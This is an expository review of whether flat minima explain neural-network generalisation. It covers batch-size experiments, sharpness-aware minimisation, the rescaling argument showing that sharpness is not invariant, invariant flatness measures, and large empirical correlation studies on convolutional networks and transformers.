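The best-known experiments on flat minima began as a study of batch size. Networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each update from a small random batch of examples. Larger batches are easier to spread over many processors, but practitioners had noticed that networks trained this way did worse on new data. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set (5,000 images for CIFAR-10). They repeated each run from five random starting points and trained until the loss stopped improving. Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case.

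They measured sharpness as the largest rise in training loss they could find by moving each weight wᵢ by at most 0.001(|wᵢ| + 1), expressed as a percentage of one plus the original loss.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
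| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Large batches led to sharper and less accurate solutions in all six rows. Keskar and colleagues call the lost test accuracy a "generalization gap". Because the training accuracies are nearly equal, this loss is roughly the difference between the large-batch and small-batch gaps in the usual sense. But the increase in sharpness is a poor guide to how much accuracy a network loses. On MNIST, sharpness rose by a factor of about 170 and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while in the last row sharpness rose by a factor of 33 and accuracy fell by 5.3 points.

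Keskar and colleagues attribute the difference to the noisier gradient estimates from small batches, which can push the weights out of a narrow valley but not a wide one. To test this, they trained networks with small batches for up to 100 passes over the data and started a large-batch run from the weights after each pass. Runs that started early ended at sharp, less accurate solutions. After enough small-batch passes, the large-batch solutions became more accurate and flatter at about the same point.

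Step size has a similar effect. In a valley with curvature h, gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh at each step, so it cannot settle where h exceeds 2/η. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) reviews attempts to derive guarantees from this fact. The guarantees cover a few settings, mainly two-layer ReLU networks, and remain sensitive to rescaling.

An appendix to the Keskar study reports results that are awkward for the flat-minima explanation. Keskar and colleagues trained the four convolutional networks with rotated, shifted and mirrored copies of the images. The deep networks then reached 90.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 65.9% on CIFAR-100 with large batches, slightly above the 89.8% and 63.1% they reached with small ones. Yet the large-batch solutions still had sharpness values of 469 and 271. Keskar and colleagues took this as a sign that augmentation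 had not fully solved the problem, but it is at least as natural to conclude that these two networks generalised well at sharp minima.

Later work also suggested a weaker link between batch size and generalisation. A batch of 5,000 allows ten updates per pass over CIFAR-10, compared with about 195 for a batch of 256. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) argues that longer training can close the generalisation gap between large and small batches. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes results that attribute the large-batch penalty to the small number of updates. It also describes training on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy.

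### Sharpness-aware minimisation

A more direct test is to reduce sharpness on purpose. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced a method, known as SAM, that minimises the highest training loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. Finding that highest point exactly would be too expensive, so each update approximates it:

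1. Compute the gradient g of the batch's loss at the current weights w.
2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient at this new point.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary downhill step using the second gradient.

For small ρ, the second gradient is approximately that of L̂ + ρ‖∇L̂‖, so the method penalises steep slopes around the solution.

SAM reduced a wide residual network's test error from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it reduced the best error of a 152-layer residual network from 20.3% to 18.4%. SAM computes two gradients per update, so Foret and colleagues allowed the ordinary CIFAR runs twice as many passes over the data. On ImageNet, 100 passes with SAM gave an error of 19.2%, below the best that ordinary training reached in up to 400 passes. The benefit was largest with corrupted labels. When the team randomly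 changed 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, test accuracy was 26.2% with ordinary training and 77.9% with SAM. In a separate check on one network, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it.

Foret and colleagues motivate SAM with a PAC-Bayes bound, but the bound depends on both the norm and the number of the weights. For an Inception network with 1.65 million weights and 50,000 training images, the bound is trivial at the usual ρ of 0.05 unless the norm of the full weight vector is below about 0.018. SAM replaces the term containing these quantities with ordinary weight decay. The theorem may have led to a good method, but it does not predict SAM's improvement.

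### Whether flatness explains the gains

SAM alters the whole course of training, so its better results do not show that lower sharpness caused the improvement. Some of Foret and colleagues' own checks are hard to reconcile with that explanation. Taking five uphill steps instead of one to search for the highest nearby loss left the CIFAR-10 test error at 2.77%. Restoring the terms that SAM drops from the exact gradient made the results worse. SAM also did better when each uphill step used only a few examples, although the theorem concerns the loss on the whole training set.

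Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, examined the question in networks small enough to prove results about. Each input is a list of 30 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The networks have two layers, and sharpness is the trace of the Hessian. When such a network fits all its training examples exactly under squared error, the trace is twice the average, over those examples, of the squared norm of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, so the network's outputs on other inputs do not affect it.

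This allows a network to memorise its training data without any loss of flatness. If the hidden units have biases (adjustable thresholds), one can give each training example its own unit that responds only to that example. The network then outputs the right answer on every training example and zero on every other input. Wen and colleagues proved that no network that fits the training data exactly is flatter. Another network, with only four active units, computes the rule correctly on every input and has the same sharpness.

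They then trained networks on 100 examples with SAM to see which kind of solution it would reach:

| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM's solution generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| Without biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| With simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

In the first and third cases, the flat-minima argument holds as a theorem (with an extra condition on the training set in the third). In the second, SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but the flatter solution generalised much worse. The last row is the most damaging to flatness as an explanation of SAM. Memorising solutions were as flat as any, yet SAM found a solution that got almost every new example right, so something other than the trace must explain why it generalised. These are toy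 networks on an artificial task, and Wen and colleagues do not claim that the same happens in large networks.

Recent evidence mostly strengthens the objection. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) studies convex problems, where ordinary gradient descent is known to generalise as well as any method can. An exact version of sharpness-aware training reaches flat minima on these problems, but some of those minima generalise strictly worse than the solutions of gradient descent. SAM itself can end at a minimum that is not flat. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found in large experiments that weight decay, data augmentation and SAM often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better generalisation. If SAM can improve a network while making it sharper, the fall in sharpness from 24 to 1.0 in Foret and colleagues' example cannot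 be the general explanation for SAM's benefits. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) adds that an account based only on flatness ignores the amount of data, and suggests that flat minima may generalise poorly when data are scarce.

Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that sharpness and a measure of complexity together account well for the generalisation gap in many settings, especially when they measured sharpness by making sizeable changes to the weights. Curvature at the solution itself could fail to account for the gap. These results give some support to the PAC-Bayes argument, which uses noise of a definite size and a second term, but less to the Hessian on its own. Large correlation studies, including one by Andriushchenko and colleagues, have been less favourable to sharpness.

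### The size of the shift

All the arguments for flatness depend on how far the weights are likely to be from where they should be. The valley picture uses the same distance for every minimum, and the bound above uses the same σ for every weight. Neither choice is necessary, since Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's boxes have sides of different lengths, and Neyshabur and colleagues point out that one could scale the noise to the size of each weight.

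In the calculation behind Akaike's criterion, the shift between the minimum of the training loss and that of the expected loss is smaller along directions of higher curvature. If the model is correctly specified, the mean squared shift along a direction of curvature h is 1/(Nh), where N is the number of training examples. With 100 examples, it is 0.00125 for curvature 8 and 0.005 for curvature 2. Multiplying each by half its curvature gives the average rise in expected loss, which is 0.005 in both directions.

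## Rewriting a network to make its minimum sharper

Besides the cancellation in Akaike's calculation, sharpness faces an objection that requires no statistics. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that one can change the weights of a ReLU network to make its minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing any of its predictions.

### A network with two weights

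The smallest example is a network with one hidden unit that takes a number x and returns f(x) = a·relu(wx), where relu(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. There is one training example, x = 1 with a target of 1, and the loss is half the squared error, so for positive w it is ½(aw − 1)². All positive weights with aw = 1 fit the training example exactly and compute the same function, relu(x).

At any of these minima the Hessian is

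| | w | a |
|---|---|---|
| **w** | a² | 1 |
| **a** | 1 | w² |

and its trace is a² + w². At (w, a) = (1, 1) the trace is 2. At (10, 0.1) it is 100.01. The determinant is a²w² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other equals the trace, which means that the largest eigenvalue also goes from 2 to 100.01. (The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction along the curve aw = 1, where the loss doesn't change.)

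Raising a by 0.01 at (1, 1) moves the output from 1 to 1.01 and raises the loss to 0.00005. At (10, 0.1), the hidden unit's value is 10 instead of 1, so the same change moves the output to 1.1 and raises the loss to 0.005. The extra curvature at the second minimum comes from this larger hidden value. Before a is changed, however, the two networks give the same output for every input, so they have the same generalisation gap.

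### The proof for ReLU networks

The argument depends on one property of ReLU units, that relu(αz) = α·relu(z) for any positive α. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the first and second layers, rescaling replaces them with αθ₁ and θ₂/α.

1. The old and new weights give the same output for every input, so L̂(αθ₁, θ₂/α) = L̂(θ₁, θ₂). This holds for all weights, not only at a minimum.
2. Differentiating both sides twice shows that the Hessian at the new weights is DHD, where H is the old Hessian and D is a diagonal matrix with 1/α for each first-layer weight and α for each second-layer weight.
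3. At a minimum H has no negative eigenvalues. Unless H is zero, its trace is therefore positive, and at least one diagonal entry h must be positive too.
4. In DHD that entry becomes h/α² if it belongs to the first layer and α²h if it belongs to the second. A small enough α in one case, or a large enough α in the other, pushes it above any chosen number M.
5. The other diagonal entries are not negative, so the trace also exceeds M. So does the largest eigenvalue, because the curvature along a single weight cannot be greater than the curvature along the steepest direction.

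In the two-weight network, α is 10, D has 0.1 and 10 on its diagonal, and the four entries of H, all initially 1, become 0.01, 1, 1 and 100. The proof also covers convolutional layers, leaky ReLU units and deeper networks. It works for networks with biases too, since one can rescale the biases along with the weights.

If network A has a smaller generalisation gap than network B and neither Hessian is zero, rescaling A can raise its trace above B's, so that the trace ranks the two networks wrongly. Rescaling B until it is sharper than A then corrects the ranking. Neither rescaling changes the generalisation gaps, so no ranking by the trace or the largest eigenvalue can be right for all equivalent weights. The theorem leaves open whether training ever reaches very lopsided weights, and whether sharpness is informative among the weights that training does reach.

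### Other ways of measuring flatness

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region in which the error stays nearly constant. Measured by the volume of that region, every minimum of a ReLU network with non-zero layers is infinitely flat. To show this, Dinh and colleagues start with a small box around the minimum in which the loss rises by less than some tolerance. Rescaling the layers maps this box to others in which the loss is just as low. If the two layers have different numbers of weights, the volume of these boxes can grow without limit. If the numbers are equal, each box keeps its volume, but continuous rescaling connects infinitely many boxes that don't overlap. In the two-weight network, with a tolerance of 0.005, the region is the strip between aw = 0.9 and aw = 1.1. The strip has width 0.2/w at a given w, so its area from w = 1 to w = W is 0.2 ln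 W, which grows without limit as W increases.

Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a small neighbourhood of the minimum. Shrinking the first layer until it fits inside the neighbourhood makes this rise large, because a permitted step can then set the layer to zero and leave a network that gives the same output for every input. For example, the weights (0.001, 1000) solve the two-weight problem perfectly, but a step of 0.001 switches the hidden unit off and raises the loss to 0.5. Keskar and colleagues also had a version that searches only a random subspace of weight space, and Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar counterexample to it for ordinary ReLU networks.

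Rescaling can make many directions steep at once, so ignoring a few steep directions and judging a minimum by the rest can still mislead. In a network with K layers of weights, one can divide every layer except the smallest by β and multiply the smallest by β^(K−1), which multiplies the curvature along each weight in the divided layers by β². If the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has m weights, at least r − m eigenvalues can be made to exceed any M at the same time. With a rank of 5,000 and a smallest layer of 640 weights, that is at least 4,360 steep directions. The bound guarantees none when m is at least r, and biases can reduce the number.

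Sharpness also depends on the variables used to describe the network. If the old weights are a smooth function of new ones, and J is the matrix of derivatives of old with respect to new, then the Hessian H at a minimum becomes JᵀHJ, because the gradient there is zero. With a single weight and the substitution θ = 10η, the curvature is 100 times as large. A non-linear substitution can do this near one minimum without changing the curvature near the others, so it can put any finite set of minima into any order of sharpness. This argument doesn't require ReLU units, but it is easier to rebut than the rescaling argument, because one can answer that everybody should use the standard variables, and rescaling is possible even in those.

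### How lopsided training can get

Rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp but not arbitrarily flat. In the two-weight network, a² + w² is never below 2aw = 2. *Flatness and Generalization* extends this to two-layer networks trained with squared error. If every hidden ReLU unit has an incoming weight vector of length 1, the smallest trace that rescaling can reach is roughly the sum of the absolute outgoing weights times the square root of the number of input features.

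That floor still allows a narrower claim about the flattest solutions. The paper assumes normally distributed inputs, labels that depend on only a few directions of the input, and as many training examples as input features. One class of solutions fits the data but generalises badly because the hidden units point in the wrong directions. However these solutions are rescaled, their trace is at least about √N times the lowest possible. If label noise is low and the network can represent the target well, every solution whose trace is within a constant factor of the lowest possible generalises. This does not contradict Wen and colleagues' finding of flat networks that memorise, because their construction relied on inputs made of 1s and −1s. The idea of a flattest solution therefore remains useful in this setting, but the result does not rank the solutions above the floor.

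Training also limits sharpness. With very small steps, gradient descent on the two-weight loss leaves w² − a² unchanged, because both squares change at the same rate. A run that starts at (10, 0) ends very close to (10, 0.1), and one that starts at (1, 1) stays there. With a larger step size of 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 2/0.1 = 20, which rules out the minimum near (10, 0.1). A sensible starting point and a reasonable step size therefore keep training away from the extreme cases in the proof, although two runs can still finish with differently balanced layers.

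Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, replied to Dinh and colleagues that gradients also change under rescaling. When the output of the two-weight network is wrong by a small amount e, its gradient is about (e, e) near (1, 1) and (0.1e, 10e) near (10, 0.1). Granziol is right that sensitivity to rescaling does not by itself make the Hessian useless in practice, since gradient descent still finds good solutions and practitioners don't rescale their networks halfway through training. But when people compare two trained networks, they treat sharpness as a property of the learned function, which nobody does with the size of a gradient. Even if the networks share an architecture, their layers may not be equally balanced.

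One of Granziol's experiments shows that sharpness can increase as validation accuracy improves, even without rescaling. It used logistic regression on MNIST, which has no hidden layer and so nothing to rescale. As weight decay rose from 0 to 0.0001 and then 0.0005, validation accuracy rose from 93.48% to 94.00% and 94.08%, while the largest Hessian eigenvalue rose from 12.26 to 14.17 and 15.84. Large weights make the model confident, and under cross-entropy a confident correct prediction leaves little curvature. Weight decay keeps the weights smaller, which makes the minimum sharper. The experiment tracked accuracy rather than the generalisation gap.

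### Weight decay breaks the tie

Shoham and colleagues reply that the proof fails once training includes weight decay, because rescaling changes the penalty but not the data loss. If the penalty is (λ/2)(w² + a²), it equals λ at (1, 1) and about 50λ at (10, 0.1), so (10, 0.1) is no longer a minimum. With λ = 0.01, the only positive weights that minimise the penalised loss are w = a = 0.995. In larger ReLU networks without biases, too, no rescaling can reduce the penalty at a minimum of the penalised loss, so each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors must have the same length.

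Shoham and colleagues conclude that good minima cannot be arbitrarily sharp under weight decay, provided the network isn't arbitrarily confident in its mistakes. They also point out that their measure, the soft rank, tends to the rank of H as λ goes to zero, which rescaling cannot change.

The reply holds for networks that have reached a minimum of the penalised loss, but getting there can take many updates. In the two-weight network with small steps, weight decay shrinks the difference w² − a² by a fraction 2ηλ per update, where η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, halving the difference takes about 6,900 updates, or 35 passes over CIFAR-10 in batches of 256. Even complete balance determines only which of the equivalent sets of weights training reaches, not whether the trace there follows the generalisation gap. Granziol's logistic regressions, where there is no such choice of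 weights, are a reason to doubt that it does.

### Measures that rescaling cannot change

The more direct repair is to define sharpness so that equivalent weights have the same value. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, do it with one extra factor. For layer l with weights w_l, let H_l be the part of the Hessian that involves only those weights. Their measure is

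κ_l = ‖w_l‖² · Tr(H_l).

Suppose a rescaling multiplies the weights of layer l by α and adjusts the other layers so that the function stays the same. A change of δ in the old weights has the same effect on the loss as a change of αδ in the new ones, so the second derivatives, and therefore Tr(H_l), shrink by a factor of α². The squared norm of the layer's weights grows by the same factor, so the product of the two, κ, stays the same. For the first layer of the two-weight network, κ is w²a², which is 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). A second version of κ uses the largest eigenvalue of H_l instead of the trace.

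Petzka and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with four initialisation schemes and four batch sizes, nine times each. For the last hidden layer, κ had a correlation of 0.91 with the generalisation gap. They then rescaled the layers of every network by random factors between 5 and 25. After this, the plain Hessian measures correlated only very weakly with the gap, while κ was unaffected. This confirms the theorem, but it is not evidence that ordinary training causes such a distortion, because the researchers introduced it themselves.

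κ is not invariant to everything. A hidden layer with m units has m independent scale factors, because one can rescale each unit separately, as *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) sets out. (One can also reorder the units, but this only shuffles the rows and columns of H and leaves its eigenvalues alone.) Take two hidden units with all four weights equal to 1, an input of 1 and a target of 2. For the first layer, κ is (1 + 1)(1 + 1) = 4. Now multiply the incoming weight of one unit by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The function is the same, but κ is (100 + 1)(0.01 + 1), or about 102. Petzka and colleagues therefore also define a measure for each unit, uᵀH_u u, where u is the vector of weights into the unit and H_u is the corresponding part of the Hessian. For the rescaled unit it is 10² × 0.1² = 1, as before.

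*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) develops the layer measure into one called relative flatness. Only one kind of unit-by-unit rescaling can still change it, which divides some of the measured layer's weights and multiplies the weights into the corresponding unit one layer earlier. Because of this exception, *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026), which builds on relative flatness, overstates the result when it credits the measure with solving the reparameterisation problem. The theory behind relative flatness also assumes that labels are locally constant in the space of features that the earlier layers compute.

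Adaptive sharpness, introduced in 2021, is the largest rise in loss within a neighbourhood that scales with the weights. The permitted changes δᵢ satisfy Σ(δᵢ/wᵢ)² ≤ ρ², so a weight ten times as large can change by ten times as much. In the two-weight network, the largest rise is about ρ² at every solution.

None of these measures survives a general non-linear change of variables. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Reparametrization-Invariant Sharpness Measure Based on Information Geometry*, wanted one that does, and chose to measure distance by how much the predicted probabilities change, not by how far the weights move. The Fisher matrix F provides this yardstick. It is the average outer product of loss gradients when the labels come from the model's own predictions. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, written as a row, their measure is

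(1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ F⁺ gᵢᵀ,

where F⁺ inverts F along the directions in which F is not zero. In new variables, with J as before, each gradient becomes gᵢJ and F becomes JᵀFJ. When F is invertible the factors of J cancel exactly. In overparameterised networks it is not, but the gradients have no component in the directions that F leaves out, so the value still doesn't change. The formula closely resembles Takeuchi's criterion, with F in place of the Hessian.

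Full invariance made only a modest difference to prediction. These are the correlations with the generalisation gap that Jang and colleagues report:

| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Information-geometric | 0.660 | 0.610 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 0.608 | 0.544 |
| Petzka and colleagues' | 0.570 | 0.555 |

Rescaling whole layers can distort the trace but not the measure of Petzka and colleagues. On MNIST, their measure still did slightly worse than the trace, which suggests that uneven scaling was not the main problem with the trace in these networks.

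### Transformers

Rescaling is only a small part of the freedom to change the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, without changing its output. Its attention layers compare two pieces of the input by multiplying one by a query matrix and the other by a key matrix, then taking the product of the results. Only the product of the two matrices matters, so we can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and undo this in the key matrix. This allows rotations and shears as well as changes of scale. The value and output matrices form a second pair with the same freedom. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) counts the redundant dimensions. If all four matrices are k × k, the layer has 4k² weights and each pair has k² redundant dimensions, so half of the weight space is redundant. With k = 512, that is 524,288 dimensions out of 1,048,576.

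Adaptive sharpness adjusts for the size of individual weights, but it can change when weight vectors are rotated, even if the network's output stays the same. Suppose a query vector and a key vector are both (1, 0), the output is their dot product, the target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns each into roughly (0.71, 0.71) and leaves the output at 1. But for small ρ, adaptive sharpness falls from ρ² to ρ²/2. Da Silva and colleagues suspect that this kind of ambiguity explains the weak relation between sharpness and generalisation that earlier work found in transformers.

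Their alternative, geodesic sharpness, treats all equivalent sets of weights as a single point in a quotient space. It measures the largest rise in loss along shortest paths (geodesics) in that space. Ignoring the bending of these paths reduces the definition to adaptive sharpness. On large vision transformers and language models, da Silva and colleagues found a stronger correlation with generalisation than any they knew of for earlier measures. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, describe the quotient space for transformers with GeLU units. Rescaling does not apply to these units because they lack ReLU's scaling property, but the redundancy in attention remains.

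*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) proves that SGD's stability limits the trace of the Hessian on the quotient, assuming squared error and an exact fit to the training data. If SGD with batch size B and step size η is stable at a solution, this trace is at most 2B/η. A small trace limits how strongly the output responds to small changes in the training inputs, and if the training examples cover the data distribution closely enough, that limits the expected loss. Miyagawa tested the 2B/η bound on a network with ten hidden units and 25 training examples, and it held for all 11 stable combinations of batch size and step size. The experiment did not test the link to generalisation.

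Removing the symmetries still leaves a choice of how to measure distance in the quotient. Da Silva and colleagues use two metrics and compare the choice to preconditioning, the rescaling of directions that some optimisers use. Shoham and colleagues point out that any metric makes the Hessian invariant, but the choice of metric can determine whether a good minimum counts as flat or sharp. They measure distance by how much the losses on individual examples change. Along a direction with curvature h and gradient variance c, the invariant curvature is then h/c, and a larger value means that the fitted model is closer to the best one. In the same direction, the measure of Jang and colleagues is c divided by the Fisher matrix's entry. This ratio is close to c/h in a well-trained network, and a smaller value is better. The two measures are therefore nearly reciprocals and favour the same solutions,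 which are sharp by the first measure and flat by the second.

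## Sharpness measured on trained networks

Ordinary training would not produce the rescaled networks of Dinh and colleagues, so sharpness could still predict the generalisation gap among networks that it does produce. Testing this requires training many networks and comparing their sharpness with their generalisation gaps.

### Thousands of small networks

Jiang and colleagues varied batch size, dropout (switching off random units during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width, with three values for each. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They repeated the experiment five times and ran it once on photographs of house numbers, which brought the total to over 10,000 networks.

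The researchers measured sharpness mainly by finding the largest change in the weights that kept the training error at or below 10%, rather than by using the Hessian. A network that tolerates only a small change counts as sharp. The best-performing version scales the change to the size of each weight and takes the most damaging direction. The table gives τ between several predictors and the generalisation gap, first for networks that differ in only one setting.

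| Setting that differs | Number of weights | Norm of weights | Sharpness | Gradient variance | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Dropout | 0 | −0.52 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| Learning rate | 0 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Depth | −0.91 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Optimiser | 0 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Weight decay | 0 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
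| Width | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Average of the rows | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.29 | |
| All pairs of networks | −0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.31 | |

Sharpness was the best of the predictors computed from the trained network. A different sharpness measure, based on a PAC-Bayes bound that also contains the norm, had a τ of 0.40 over all pairs. The path norm had a τ of 0.37, and a bound built from the spectral norms of the layers had a τ of −0.54. The number of weights did worse than chance because deeper networks had smaller gaps. The variance of the gradients at the end of training had a positive τ in every row, a result Jiang and colleagues had not seen reported before.

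For comparison, a ranking of the networks by their true gaps plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points averaged 0.49 over the seven settings, slightly below sharpness. Over all pairs it reached 0.71, well above sharpness.

Sharpness looks less impressive against the last column of the table, which scores rankings based on rules practitioners already believed, for example that larger learning rates, more dropout and deeper networks give smaller gaps. The seven rules average 0.59 without using the trained weights. For learning rate and weight decay, sharpness scored almost the same as the rule, so it may only have reflected which setting each network had.

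Jiang and colleagues calculated how much information a measure gives about which of two networks has the larger generalisation gap when up to two of the hyperparameters are already known. On a scale from 0 to 1, sharpness scored 0.054 in its least favourable case, the highest of any measure. A ranking of the true gaps with noise added scored 0.164.

### Failures that an average hides

Dziugaite and colleagues rejected such averages, arguing that a theory of generalisation should hold in every situation it is meant to cover. They compared 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of networks, trained on CIFAR-10 or the house numbers. For each comparison, they changed one setting, such as raising the depth from 3 to 4, and trained ten networks with each value, which gives 100 pairs. A measure's score was the share of pairs it put in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs whose generalisation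 gaps differed more. They then took each measure's worst score over all the comparisons.

By this standard all 24 measures failed, because each predicted the wrong direction every time in at least one comparison. Sharpness had been the most promising candidate under Jiang and colleagues' averages, but it did no better than the rest under worst-case scoring.

That standard is severe because a measure fails if it does badly in one comparison, however well it does in the others. Dziugaite and colleagues treat the result as a reason to look for where each measure fails. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of adding training data, but the effect of changing depth was much harder to predict. One measure, based on tolerance to random noise scaled to the weights, predicted the change from depth 3 to depth 4 well but failed completely from 4 to 5. Nearly all its failures came from CIFAR-10,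 where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

The two studies' averages also differ. On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that did much better than chance when depth changed, whereas sharpness had a τ of 0.82 for depth in the earlier study. Part of the reason may be that most of the earlier networks used dropout and none of the later ones did. If dropout can make the difference, the 0.82 is weak evidence about other networks.

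### Transformers and fine-tuned models

Both studies used small convolutional networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested larger models and mostly used adaptive sharpness, which rescaling cannot change. They also made the test easier to pass by comparing only models with the same architecture, training set and measurement points, because the explanation based on two shifted loss surfaces relies on a single training surface. They looked for a high correlation between sharpness and test error or, failing that, low test error in the flattest models.

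A classifier that fits its training data can become flatter just by scaling up its outputs, because the loss has little curvature where predictions are confident and correct. The researchers therefore measured sharpness both with the original outputs and after normalising their spread.

The first group contained 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. The second group of 72 consisted of CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures, and 71 versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet with random settings. The third contained 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Finally, the team trained 200 ResNet18s and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error.

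The table gives the lowest and highest τ between adaptive sharpness and test error over the neighbourhood sizes they tried.

| Models | Worst-case, normalised | Worst-case, raw outputs | Average-case, normalised | Average-case, raw outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, ImageNet | −0.11 to 0.09 | −0.42 to −0.34 | 0.42 to 0.46 | −0.55 to 0.13 |
| Same, with extra pre-training | −0.49 to −0.45 | −0.13 to −0.10 | −0.25 to −0.11 | −0.11 to −0.02 |
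| CLIP, ImageNet | −0.08 to 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.20 | −0.21 to −0.03 | 0.06 to 0.19 |
| BERT, MNLI | −0.09 to 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.04 | −0.37 to 0.01 | −0.34 to 0.04 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-10 | −0.04 to 0.30 | −0.36 to 0.26 | −0.46 to 0.18 | −0.53 to −0.20 |
| Transformers, CIFAR-10 | −0.39 to −0.20 | −0.68 to −0.18 | −0.40 to −0.11 | −0.46 to −0.41 |

One result clearly favours sharpness. For the transformers trained on ImageNet alone, average-case sharpness with normalised outputs had a τ of at least 0.42. Its τ was negative for transformers with extra pre-training on a larger version of ImageNet, so the result depends on pre-training. The pre-trained models also generalised better than the others, although their worst-case sharpness was much higher.

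The BERT result is weaker evidence than it looks. In the main comparison, the correlation between worst-case sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04, but all 50 models did about equally well on MNLI, so there was little variation to predict. The models differed far more on HANS, a test set built to detect reliance on shortcuts, with errors on one part ranging from 45% to 95%. Sharpness did not predict which models did better there either. However, HANS comes from a different source than the training data, so error on it does not measure the generalisation gap.

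These figures are for test error, but the pattern for the generalisation gap is similar. The choice of measure makes little difference for the CIFAR-10 models because their training errors are at most 1%.

### Right within groups, wrong across them

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested 12 definitions of sharpness on CIFAR-10, in the experiment closest to Jiang and colleagues' design. They varied the learning rate, the strength of SAM, data augmentation, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images. Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. But across all the ResNets, τ for worst-case adaptive sharpness in the main comparison was only 0.30 with normalised outputs and −0.36 without.

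In an invented example, three networks trained without augmentation have sharpness values of 1, 2 and 3 and test errors of 10%, 11% and 12%. Three trained with augmentation have sharpness values of 4, 5 and 6 and test errors of 5%, 6% and 7%. Ranking the networks by sharpness orders all six pairs within the groups correctly and all nine pairs across the groups incorrectly, so Kendall's τ is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2.

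Sharpness without the adaptive scaling had a weakly positive τ for the ResNets under every variant, between 0.14 and 0.30. For the transformers, all 12 definitions gave a negative τ at all four neighbourhood sizes. Correcting for rescaling therefore did not make sharpness a reliable predictor of the generalisation gap in this experiment, and for the ResNets it often made the ranking worse.

### The learning rate as a common cause

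Gradient descent with learning rate η cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η, so a larger learning rate leads to flatter solutions. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness also fell as the learning rate rose, especially among networks with the same augmentation and mixup settings, though no such theorem covers this measure.

Whether sharpness looks like a good predictor depends on how the learning rate affects generalisation. When ResNets are trained from random weights, large learning rates often help, so the flatter networks often generalise better. In fine-tuning, a large learning rate can damage the model's existing useful features. CLIP models fine-tuned with larger learning rates were flatter but did worse on altered versions of ImageNet, such as sketches. On one of these test sets, made up of difficult natural photographs, τ for worst-case sharpness with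 raw outputs was between −0.58 and −0.45.

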